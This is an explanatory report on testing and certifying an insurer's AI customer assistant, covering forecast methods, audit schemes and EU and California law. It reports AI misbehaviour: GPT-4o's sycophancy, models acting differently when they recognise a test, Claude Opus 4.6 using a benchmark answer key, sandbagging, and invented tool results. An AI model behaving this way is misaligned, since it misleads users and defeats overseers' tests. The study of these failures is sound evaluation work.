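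The insurer has to certify the application in its deployment, and the certificate has to name everything that could change the result:

- the foundation model, the adapter and the saved checkpoint
- the compressed format, the program that produced it and the software that runs it
- the temperature, the maximum length of a reply and any other generation settings
- the exact text of the standing instructions
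- the edition of the policy documents and the settings of the retrieval software
- the version, rules and thresholds of each filter, the order in which the filters run and the information each one receives
- the tools that the assistant can use and the records it can reach under each login
- the users, languages and channels it serves, and what it does with messages from outside that range

The insurer's draft certificate leaves out the compressed format, the temperature and the permissions, so the insurer could give the assistant access to every customer's records without breaking the certificate's terms. Suppliers can also update rented components, such as a moderation filter, without telling their customers. To know when to test again, the insurer would need a contract that fixes the version or requires notice of changes.

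## Do tests before release predict behaviour after release?

Even if the insurer's certificate lists every component and setting, it describes only a test that has already taken place. The insurer needs to know how the assistant will behave over the next six months. OpenAI has published two useful pieces of evidence on how well tests predict behaviour. One is an account of a release that went wrong after good test results, and the other is a study that compared forecasts for several models with how the models behaved in use.

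### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it performs in the real world. It attributes the gap to three limitations of current testing.

Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. On a multiple-choice test, a model can often use a shortcut to find the right answer. An assistant might pass a quiz on the insurer's policies because the correct option is usually the longest, and then explain one of those policies wrongly in a letter.

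Good benchmark scores also don't reliably predict behaviour in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as agreeing with false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. An insurer that uses preference tuning to make its letters kinder would be doing much the same thing. The safety report infers that some harms appear only after release, but the study supports only the weaker conclusion that the standard benchmarks were the wrong tests. The researchers found these errors by looking for them, so a better test could have caught the problem.

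Finally, testers can't anticipate every way a system will fail, because people use it for so many purposes. Red teaming doesn't remove this limitation. Its results depend on who is on the team, what instructions and tools they have, and how many rounds of attack they make, so a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

The safety report also says that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. This claim is too strong for common, checkable errors, such as a misquoted insurance excess, but fair for rare failures and for questions that may change after release.

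### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had gone through. Automated tests of the model's abilities, personality and usefulness generally gave good results. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could have blocked the release mostly covered harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health.

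Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mainly about its tone and style, and they did not specifically report sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model on the basis of good quantitative results, despite the unease of a few testers.

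The cause seems to have been a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

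By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The trial with users could not have caught this failure, because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. The insurer would have the same problem if it judged its assistant by customers' ratings. A policyholder who is told that their burst pipe is covered will probably give a thumbs-up, and may learn only weeks later that the answer was wrong. Training on those ratings would reward the assistant for overstating what the policy covers.

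OpenAI could also have tested for this failure. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its published specification for the model has a section against sycophancy. The case is therefore only weak evidence that testing can't predict behaviour. It is strong evidence that good results on one set of tests are little help in predicting a failure that none of them measures. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems of this kind block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions.

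### Replaying real conversations with a new model

In 2026 OpenAI published a method, deployment simulation, that tests a new model on the conversations people had with the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from the current model's recent traffic, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
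2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the list of failures and the grader's instructions for each one, then count how often each failure occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

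The questions are representative because they come from real users, and nobody has to think of them in advance. The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't show how a user would react to that reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

The study applied the method to four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. A GPT-5 model graded the replies for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concerned harmful content or conduct, such as harassment, help with violent crime or encouraging emotional dependence on the model. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

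Williams and colleagues made two simpler forecasts for comparison. One used OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts, which are real ones that led earlier models to misbehave. The other assumed that each failure would be as common in the new model as in the last one.

### How accurate the forecasts were

When a failure's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases. The difficult prompts covered only nine kinds of harmful content, which had 13 changes of this size. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of them correctly (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the difficult prompts.

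The gap between 92% and 54% makes the difficult prompts look worse than they were. Three of their six mistakes concerned extremist content, on which every model had a perfect score, so the scores could not predict a rise or a fall. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the difficult prompts in seven. Both percentages also cover only the rates that changed a lot, and nobody knows before a release which rates those will be. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the simulation got 20 right and the difficult prompts 16.

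Predicting the actual rate is harder. The forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study. If a failure really occurs in 10 replies out of 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 7. Some errors were much larger, as these results for GPT-5.4 show (all figures are failures per 100,000 replies):

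| Failure | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating facts the model's own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
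| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result, a forecast of a threefold increase that did happen. The last row shows its worst error, a 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. In an application with 10,000 replies a day, the forecast rate would produce about one case every six days, while the real rate would produce three or four a day.

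Across all 20 failures, the simulation for GPT-5.4 was no better than assuming that failure rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. It was closer for 11 of them, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues explain that many rates barely changed between the two models, which made "no change" a good forecast, and that their simulation has a built-in bias that shows up mainly in those cases. Among the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer for eight.

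That explanation is plausible, but it gives little reassurance to someone deciding whether to release a model. A forecast that assumes no change can never predict that a new model will be worse than the old one. The simulation can, and some of its warnings were right, but a reader can't tell in advance which of its forecasts will be like the first row of the table and which like the last.

The published figures for GPT-5.4 come from forecasts registered after its release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released the model. After the release they improved the simulation, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they looked at the results. The forecasts for the earlier models were entirely retrospective.

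After seeing the results, Williams and colleagues found and corrected two mistakes. One had weakened the difficult-prompt forecasts, and the other had made the assumption of unchanged rates look worse than it was. After the corrections, the simulation still predicted the rates for GPT-5.4 better than the difficult prompts did, but the difference was only just statistically significant, and they caution against treating it as confirmed. The forecasts made before the release did not clearly beat either simpler method.

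### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users now ask different things or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 answer two sets of conversation openings, one from GPT-5.2's traffic and one from its own. Any difference between the two failure rates comes from the change in users' messages. If GPT-5.4's simulated failure rate on its own openings still differs from its real one, the simulation's inaccuracy explains the gap.

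Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had copied the real product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software that serves customers. They have since corrected this, but another round of forecasts, checked after release, is needed to show how much it helped.

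Users' messages still affect how often a model fails. In many cases, the rate of a given failure varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, though some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the standing instructions. The variation is a problem for any certificate that lasts six months, because a rate measured at the start may be wrong later in that period. Williams and colleagues think recent conversations are probably the best basis for a forecast.

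The automated search for new kinds of failure has had one success so far. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, in the simulated replies before release. The team found no new kind of failure in GPT-5.4's real traffic. Neither result is strong evidence about very rare failures, and OpenAI does not expect deployment simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. It therefore presents the method as a supplement to red teaming.

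### Public conversations for outside testers

Only OpenAI has access to ChatGPT's private traffic, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, to see what outsiders could do. WildChat's creators gave people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the conversations.

Williams and colleagues' forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were still informative, correctly predicting which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

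*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports further results for a slightly different set of models. About 95% of the forecasts made from WildChat were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is precise enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to check whether a failure stays below a limit such as 1 in 1,000. The errors were about 37 times larger for six failures connected with tools and longer tasks. WildChat consists mainly of short chats, and 3% of the sample contained only a greeting.

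Outsiders also can't usually see the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Hiding it from the grader made the forecasts only a little worse on average, but the error roughly tripled for one failure, concealing uncertainty. This is probably because a confident reply looks the same whether or not the reasoning expressed doubt.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Their ranking closely matched the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. They warn that the judge may favour OpenAI's models. They aren't sure why the rankings agree, since both methods may be measuring general quality.

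The insurer could use WildChat to compare the open-weight models it is considering, and later to check whether fine-tuning has made its checkpoint worse in ordinary conversation. But it can't use the dataset to estimate how often the assistant will misstate the insurer's own policies.

### Forecasting the insurer's failure rates

The results for ChatGPT may not carry over to a company's application. Williams and colleagues excluded traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, and from the interface that other firms use to build applications on OpenAI's models. They also excluded conversations with attached files, and an insurer would often receive files such as photographs of damage or a plumber's invoice.

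A first deployment has no earlier traffic to replay. The insurer can use letters and chats that its clerks answered, but the clerks' replies would shape the rest of a conversation differently from the assistant's. A small pilot would supply some real conversation openings. From the second checkpoint onwards, the insurer could replay traffic from earlier checkpoints. At 10,000 conversations a day, it would take 20 days to collect 200,000, the number the study used for each of the first three models.

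Suppose the insurer wants to replace checkpoint 7, which it currently runs, with checkpoint 8. It draws 20,000 conversation openings from the last few weeks and has checkpoint 8 answer them, using the current instructions, filters and policy documents. Before trusting the result, it should have checkpoint 7 answer the same openings again. If checkpoint 7 misstated the cover in 40 of its real replies but only 10 of its simulated ones, the simulation differs from the real application in some important way, and the number of misstatements found for checkpoint 8 is probably too low as well.

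Behaviour after release is harder to predict when a model uses tools. If a conversation from March is replayed in June, an assistant that looks up a claim may find that the record has changed, and a new checkpoint should not be able to alter live records during a test. The problem was harder still for OpenAI's coding agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls in one task. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date and a database of past responses. A model that tried to tell the simulated sessions from real ones picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model had none of these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

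This result shows that the sessions looked realistic, but not that they predict failure rates after release. The insurer's task is simpler because its assistant mostly reads records. The insurer could let both checkpoints use a copy of the database.

To protect privacy, OpenAI automatically removed identifying details from its conversations, but the insurer's assistant can't find the right record without a name or policy number. The insurer would have to replace each customer's details with invented ones that match in the conversation and the copied database, or run the whole test inside its secure systems.

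The insurer should also leave a margin for error. If its forecasts could be wrong by a factor of five, as some of OpenAI's were, it would need a forecast below 1 in 5,000 to be reasonably confident of meeting a limit of 1 in 1,000, and even that margin would be too small for a 21-fold error.

Williams and colleagues use the same grader before and after release, so the forecast failure rate can match the rate measured after release even if the grader misses half the failures both times.

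OpenAI also measured its own models, with its own graders, on data that nobody else can see, so no outsider can repeat the main study. It deserves some credit for publishing the comparison in which its method did not perform best and for correcting an error that had been in its favour. No other company has yet shown that the method works as well on its own models.

### When a model recognises a test

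A model might behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The tests included mathematics problems, programming tasks and scenarios designed to elicit deception. GPT-5.2 identified between 98.9% and 100% of the test transcripts as tests, depending on the type of test. It wrongly classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, often because a user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, according to OpenAI.

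The detector relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". A person could have spotted most of these. The result therefore mainly shows that traditional tests look nothing like ordinary use, which would be a problem even if models didn't notice the difference.

It also doesn't show that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the tests. The detector was a separate copy of the model that was given the whole transcript and asked a direct question. The copy that did the work may not have recognised that it was in a test, and a model can recognise a test without changing its answer.

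The model's written reasoning is somewhat better evidence. In the tests for deception and for cheating on tasks, GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned that it might be in a safety test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Its reasoning covered oversight more broadly, such as what a grader might want, in 62% to 76% of these tests and 0.12% of real conversations. A second model judged that such reasoning affected decisions more often in the tests than in the simulated conversations, though this is still one model's interpretation of another's reasoning.

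The best evidence comes from experiments that change whether a model believes it is being tested but keep the task the same. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) summarises one by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers had trained a model to stop acting covertly against its instructions. It acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. At least part of the apparent improvement therefore depended on the model's belief that it was being tested.

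A model can also exploit a test it has recognised. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while answering questions from the web-research benchmark BrowseComp, worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Its score on those questions does not measure how well it would research a question that had no answer key.

A model's recognition that it is being tested doesn't always appear in what it writes. Anthropic examined its models' internal states and found signs of this recognition on about 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive actions, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic did not measure whether the models' behaviour changed along with these signs, so these figures alone don't establish how misleading the test results were.

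**Deliberate underperformance**, or sandbagging, is the opposite problem: a model does worse in a test than it could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have observed it in experiments. It is most dangerous in tests for harmful abilities, where a low score looks reassuring. A supplier's report that its base model can't help anyone make a weapon could be wrong because the model sandbagged. If the assistant underperformed in a test of whether it explains policies correctly, the insurer might reject a good assistant but would not release a bad one.

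### Measuring the Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that assessors should stop asking whether a model is aware of a test and measure how much its behaviour changes. They define the Evaluation Differential as

ED = rate in test-like conditions − rate in deployment-like conditions

The assessor gives the model the same tasks in both conditions and scores the replies the same way. The conditions differ in their wording, instructions, tools and other surroundings. Each kind of behaviour has its own ED, so a model could have a large ED for deception and none for arithmetic.

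In a hypothetical example, a model deceives its users in 5% of test cases, and its developer claims that the rate in use will be below 10%. If ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5% plus 20 percentage points, or 25%, which is well above the developer's limit even though the test result was well below it.

A single average score can't show whether a model behaves differently when a test looks like real use, however many tests go into it. Suppose half of an assessor's tests are recognisable as tests and half look like real use. One model behaves well every time in the first half and never in the second, while another behaves well half the time in both. Both models score 50%, but the first will behave badly with every real user.

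How ED affects a certificate depends on what the certificate claims. If the insurer's assistant revealed an address during a test, it can reveal addresses, whatever ED is. A claim that it misstates the cover in 0.4% of conversations becomes less reliable when ED is large or unknown. A claim that some rate is below a limit may be false, as in the example of deception. If failures are known to be more common in a test than in use, the test's failure rate is a valid upper limit on the real rate. A red team's success rate might serve as such a limit, although the insurer would have to show that ordinary use is less demanding.

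Vishwarupe and colleagues propose doing this with an audit called TRACE. The auditor writes down the exact claim, then builds the two sets of conditions and checks whether independent people can tell them apart. The auditor runs the same tasks in both and removes suspicious features one at a time to see which ones change the behaviour. The audit produces a narrower version of the original claim. If nobody can construct realistic conditions, as with an exam question that exists only as a test, the auditor must report ED as unknown.

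The audit is so far a proposal. Vishwarupe and colleagues applied it to published incidents but did not run it on a model themselves. For the training against covert behaviour, they concluded only that the result might not hold in use, because suppressing the reasoning made the model less aware of the test without making the test a realistic deployment.

To calculate ED, the auditor needs the failure rate under realistic conditions, but could put that rate straight into the certificate instead. ED is most useful for judging how far to trust other tests, such as a supplier's benchmark results, that nobody has repeated under realistic conditions.

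### Evaluation awareness in an insurance assistant

Evaluation awareness matters less for the insurer than for a company testing whether its most capable model would deceive its developers. The insurer can draw its test questions from real correspondence and send them through the finished application, with the usual instructions and a normal login, so that little distinguishes a test from a real conversation. The published evidence also comes mainly from large models made by OpenAI and Anthropic. A smaller open-weight model may be worse at recognising tests, though the insurer would need to check this.

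How well a test predicts behaviour after release also depends on the type of failure. An assistant that misreads an exclusion clause can't avoid the mistake just by noticing that it is being tested, although it might reason a little more carefully. But a model that can refuse a request for someone's address might do so more reliably when the request looks like a safety test than when it seems to come from a husband filling in a form. The insurer should therefore worry most about its tests for data leaks and dangerous advice, which also rely most on invented messages.

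The insurer can measure ED for these failures directly. For example, its staff could write 500 requests for other customers' data in the blunt style of a public benchmark, then place the same requests inside conversations copied from real ones, with greetings, spelling mistakes and a half-finished claim. If the assistant reveals the data in five of the blunt versions and 20 of the realistic ones, ED is 1% − 4%, or −3 percentage points. The insurer should base its decision on the 4% and be suspicious of benchmark results for this failure.

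This comparison would detect any effect of the wording, whether or not the model had recognised a test. That is an advantage because the insurer cares about the failure rate, whatever its cause. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute in which a measure of sycophancy differed by 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased in other ways. Policyholders use both forms, such as "Does my policy cover burst pipes?" and "My policy covers burst pipes, so when will you pay?" A test that used only questions would miss any failures that the second form causes.

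The insurer should also remove obvious signs of a test from its test material. A model could easily recognise a planted customer record for "Test Person" at "1 Example Street" as artificial, or a series of requests that all come from the same new account. Planted records should have ordinary names, plausible claims and a few years of history, and test messages should arrive through the same website as everyone else's.

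## What do existing certificates, audits and laws attest?

The insurer could write and sign its own certificate, but customers may give more weight to one from an established scheme. The British Standards Institution (BSI) sells assessments of AI products and of the companies that run them. Singapore has announced a scheme for firms that test AI systems, and the European Union and California have passed laws on how companies or outsiders check these systems. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* advises buyers to ask what a scheme assesses, which requirements it uses, who carries out the assessment and what others will recognise the certificate for.

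| Scheme | What it assesses | Evidence | Result | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Policies, procedures and records | Certificate that the management system meets the standard | Normally after three years, with yearly checks |
| BSI performance assessment | A finished language-model application | Tests of its answers | Report on results, strengths and areas for improvement | Describes only the version tested |
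| BSI risk-management assessment | One AI product, model, module or system | How its developer identifies, controls and manages risks | Certificate, technical report and BSI Mark of Trust | Not reported |
| Singapore's tester accreditation | A testing firm | Technical competence, good standing, finances and readiness | Accreditation of the firm | Not reported |
| EU self-assessment | A high-risk AI system | The provider's own check of its documents and quality system | Declaration signed by the provider | On a substantial change |
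| EU outside assessment | A high-risk AI system, mainly in biometrics | An independent body's check of the documents and quality system | Certificate | After four years at most, or on a substantial change |
| California's covered audit | A company's controls for complying with state law | The auditor's documented findings | Report with a signed statement | No term in the law |

Only BSI's performance assessment centres on testing the answers that customers would receive.

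### Certificates for organisations, products and testers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI. An auditor might check that the insurer has a procedure for investigating complaints about wrong answers and that staff follow it. The standard sets no maximum error rate. The insurer could therefore hold a certificate while its assistant misstated the cover in 1 of 50 conversations, as long as staff recorded and handled the errors as the procedures require. The certificate would also stay valid when the insurer replaced checkpoint 7 with checkpoint 8.

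In *Audits, not essays*, Voica argues that companies selling AI applications should seek such certificates. Voica is an executive at Synthesia, which makes AI video software and says it was the first generative AI company to gain the certificate, in 2024. He reports that the certificate greatly shortened sales negotiations, because large customers want proof that someone has audited a supplier's controls. This is good evidence that buyers value the certificate, but it doesn't show that certified products fail less often.

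In 2022, a few videos got past Synthesia's moderation, and state actors used them to spread disinformation. In response, the company banned news-like and political videos from non-enterprise accounts and let NIST red-team its safety processes. An auditor of the management system could confirm that Synthesia has a procedure for responding to such incidents, but only tests of the product can show how many videos still get past moderation.

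BSI announced three schemes on 14 October 2026. Its performance assessment covers finished applications such as chatbots, document-retrieval systems and summarisers. BSI can test whether answers are correct, relevant, consistent with the facts and free of toxic language. The tests run on the whole application, so the results reflect the customer's own data, instructions, retrieval software and guardrails. The customer can show the independent evaluation to buyers.

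BSI's risk-management assessment ends in a certificate and comes with the BSI Mark of Trust. It refers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894. It assesses how well a developer manages the risks of one product, so it is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001. But the insurer's customers could easily take a Mark of Trust on the website to mean that the assistant's answers are reliable. They would learn more about reliability from the performance assessment's report, which comes without a certificate.

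Singapore's scheme accredits the testing firms instead. *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced the programme in May, and that AI Verify Foundation was to launch it by the third quarter of 2026. The foundation will check each firm's finances, readiness to operate, and technical competence against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit. It will charge no fees, which removes a financial reason to accredit weak firms.

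Accreditation would help the insurer choose a tester, but a competent firm can still run a poor test if the client asks for one. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, told The Straits Times that many testers may only run public benchmarks or generic attacks against a client's system. He thinks this is a useful start but wants tests designed for each application and its tools, data and threats. Vulcan sells such tests and has expressed interest in the programme, but the evidence on benchmarks and retrieval supports his view.

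### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems largely according to their use. Annex III lists eight areas in which a system can be high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system in one of these areas can be exempt from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task and does not profile people. AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices, can also be high-risk.

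Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on the market or into service. In seven of the eight high-risk areas the Act lists, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) carries out this assessment itself. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documents against the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration of conformity.

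The rules are stricter for biometric systems. A provider can assess its own system only if it has fully applied technical standards or specifications that the EU recognises for this purpose. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. BSI's third scheme follows this procedure for systems such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition, but Biometric Update reports that BSI is still seeking designation, so for now the scheme only helps companies prepare. DEKRA, a rival assessor with Dutch accreditation for the same types of system, has not announced a designation either.

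The insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk. Annex III includes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not AI that answers questions about home and motor policies. If the insurer served customers in the EU, its main duty under the Act would be to tell them they are talking to a machine. The Act would not require a conformity assessment, so the insurer would have no EU declaration or certificate.

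An organisation that builds an application on another company's model, and puts it into service under its own name, is the provider of that application from the start. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that takes over someone else's finished system can also acquire a provider's duties. This happens if it

- puts its own name on a high-risk system
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system
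- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the insurer buys a high-risk tool for ranking job applicants and fine-tunes it on its own past hiring decisions. This is a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment, if the original assessment did not plan for the change and the change affects the tool's compliance with the Act. Because fine-tuning can change a model in unintended ways, the insurer could not safely assume that compliance was unaffected. The insurer would also take on a provider's duties if it adapted its customer assistant to set health insurance prices, though it could still assess that system itself.

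The Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models, who must document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. If the original developer trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, a third would be about 3.3 trillion. The insurer's 5,000 letters, at 400 tokens each and three passes through the data, come to 6 million tokens, less than one part in 500,000 of the threshold. The threshold is easy to apply but a poor guide to safety, since Guo and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with 100 harmless examples.

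None of the Act's duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and delayed those for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028.

Even a completed conformity assessment would not show that failures are rarer than a fixed limit. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires providers to state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. If the insurer's assistant were high-risk, the instructions could include the limit of 1 wrong statement in 1,000 conversations, but the insurer would still have to choose that limit.

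### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. Neither creates a general duty to have an audit, and SB 813 expressly leaves companies free to develop, deploy or operate an AI system without one. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading.

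AB 1405 regulates the people who perform a "covered AI audit", an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also sets out what the auditor's report must contain:

- the scope, objectives and results of the audit
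- ways to fix any deficiencies, where appropriate
- whether the company followed its own safety protocols
- the limitations of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access or evidence
- a signed statement that the audit met the law's requirements.

By signing, the auditor therefore attests to how the audit was done, and readers have to look at the results to learn about the AI. The list of limitations is the most useful item for anyone relying on the report, because the auditor has to disclose there any filter that nobody tested and any records that the company withheld. But the audited company is the only party the auditor has to give the report to, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

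SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of auditors, which the state will designate as independent verification organisations if they have proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use, and the state can later suspend or end a designation. The versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an earlier draft defined an audit as a check of whether an AI system met minimum safety and reliability requirements under state law. The final version defines it as a check of a company's internal controls, which makes it more like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit than a test of an assistant's answers.

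Both laws require California to post disclaimers stating that registering an auditor does not mean the state endorses it, and that publishing criteria for verification organisations does not mean the state endorses any AI system. These disclaimers matter because auditors must print their state-issued registration numbers on advertisements for covered audits, and readers could mistake the numbers for state approval.

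The laws' effect on liability is much weaker than SB 813's first drafts proposed. One draft would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if its model had a certificate at the time. A later draft would have had courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The final law makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

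In a guide on Mondaq, a law firm says this phrase is unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour. The wording would also allow courts to count an audit against the company. If an auditor had warned the insurer that its privacy filter failed on messages in Polish, and the insurer released the assistant anyway, a customer whose address leaked could use the report against the insurer.

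Nine days after Newsom signed the laws, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved the deadline for the verification organisations' application rules from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and the deadline for setting up the auditor registry from 1 January 2029 to 1 December 2027. It did not change the date from which auditors must register.

The order also asked for recommendations on stricter rules, and Newsom released them on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would require AI companies to undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and the state would set the baseline standards. These are still proposals, and legislators cannot introduce new bills until 7 December. The debate mainly concerns the companies that build the most powerful models, so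 even if enacted, the rules might not apply to an insurer that adapts an open-weight model.

### Can an audit show that a system is safe?

In 2024 the AI Security Institute, which judged the science too young for certification, described an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. It also warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. The institute had been working for about a year and had reported results for four language models. Its statements are good evidence of what experienced testers thought possible then, but they should not be quoted as its current view because methods have changed since.

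Many evaluators were still doubtful in September 2026. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it was very difficult to learn much about how a model behaves outside the settings tested. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that testers are losing the ability to evaluate how a model behaves when it believes nobody is watching. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that people disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise.

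Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less reliable as testers move from models to whole systems and then to groups of AI agents, because each step adds sources of variation. The insurer's test still has to cover the whole application, because customers experience the variation that retrieval and filters cause. Reuel's point is a much stronger argument against testing groups of agents that act on their own for hours, where each trial is expensive and small differences can build up.

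Lack of time also weakens audits. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release. It narrowed its assessment to fit that time, but then received only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard on evaluators' working conditions, states that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies models' capabilities, said outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. The developer sets its own release date, so it could give testers more time.

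Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, accepts that it is hard to know whether any set of evaluations is enough, but he counts their results among the industry's best evidence on safety. Mallen agrees that findings can be very meaningful. He thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they don't do it to serve a long-term goal beyond that task.

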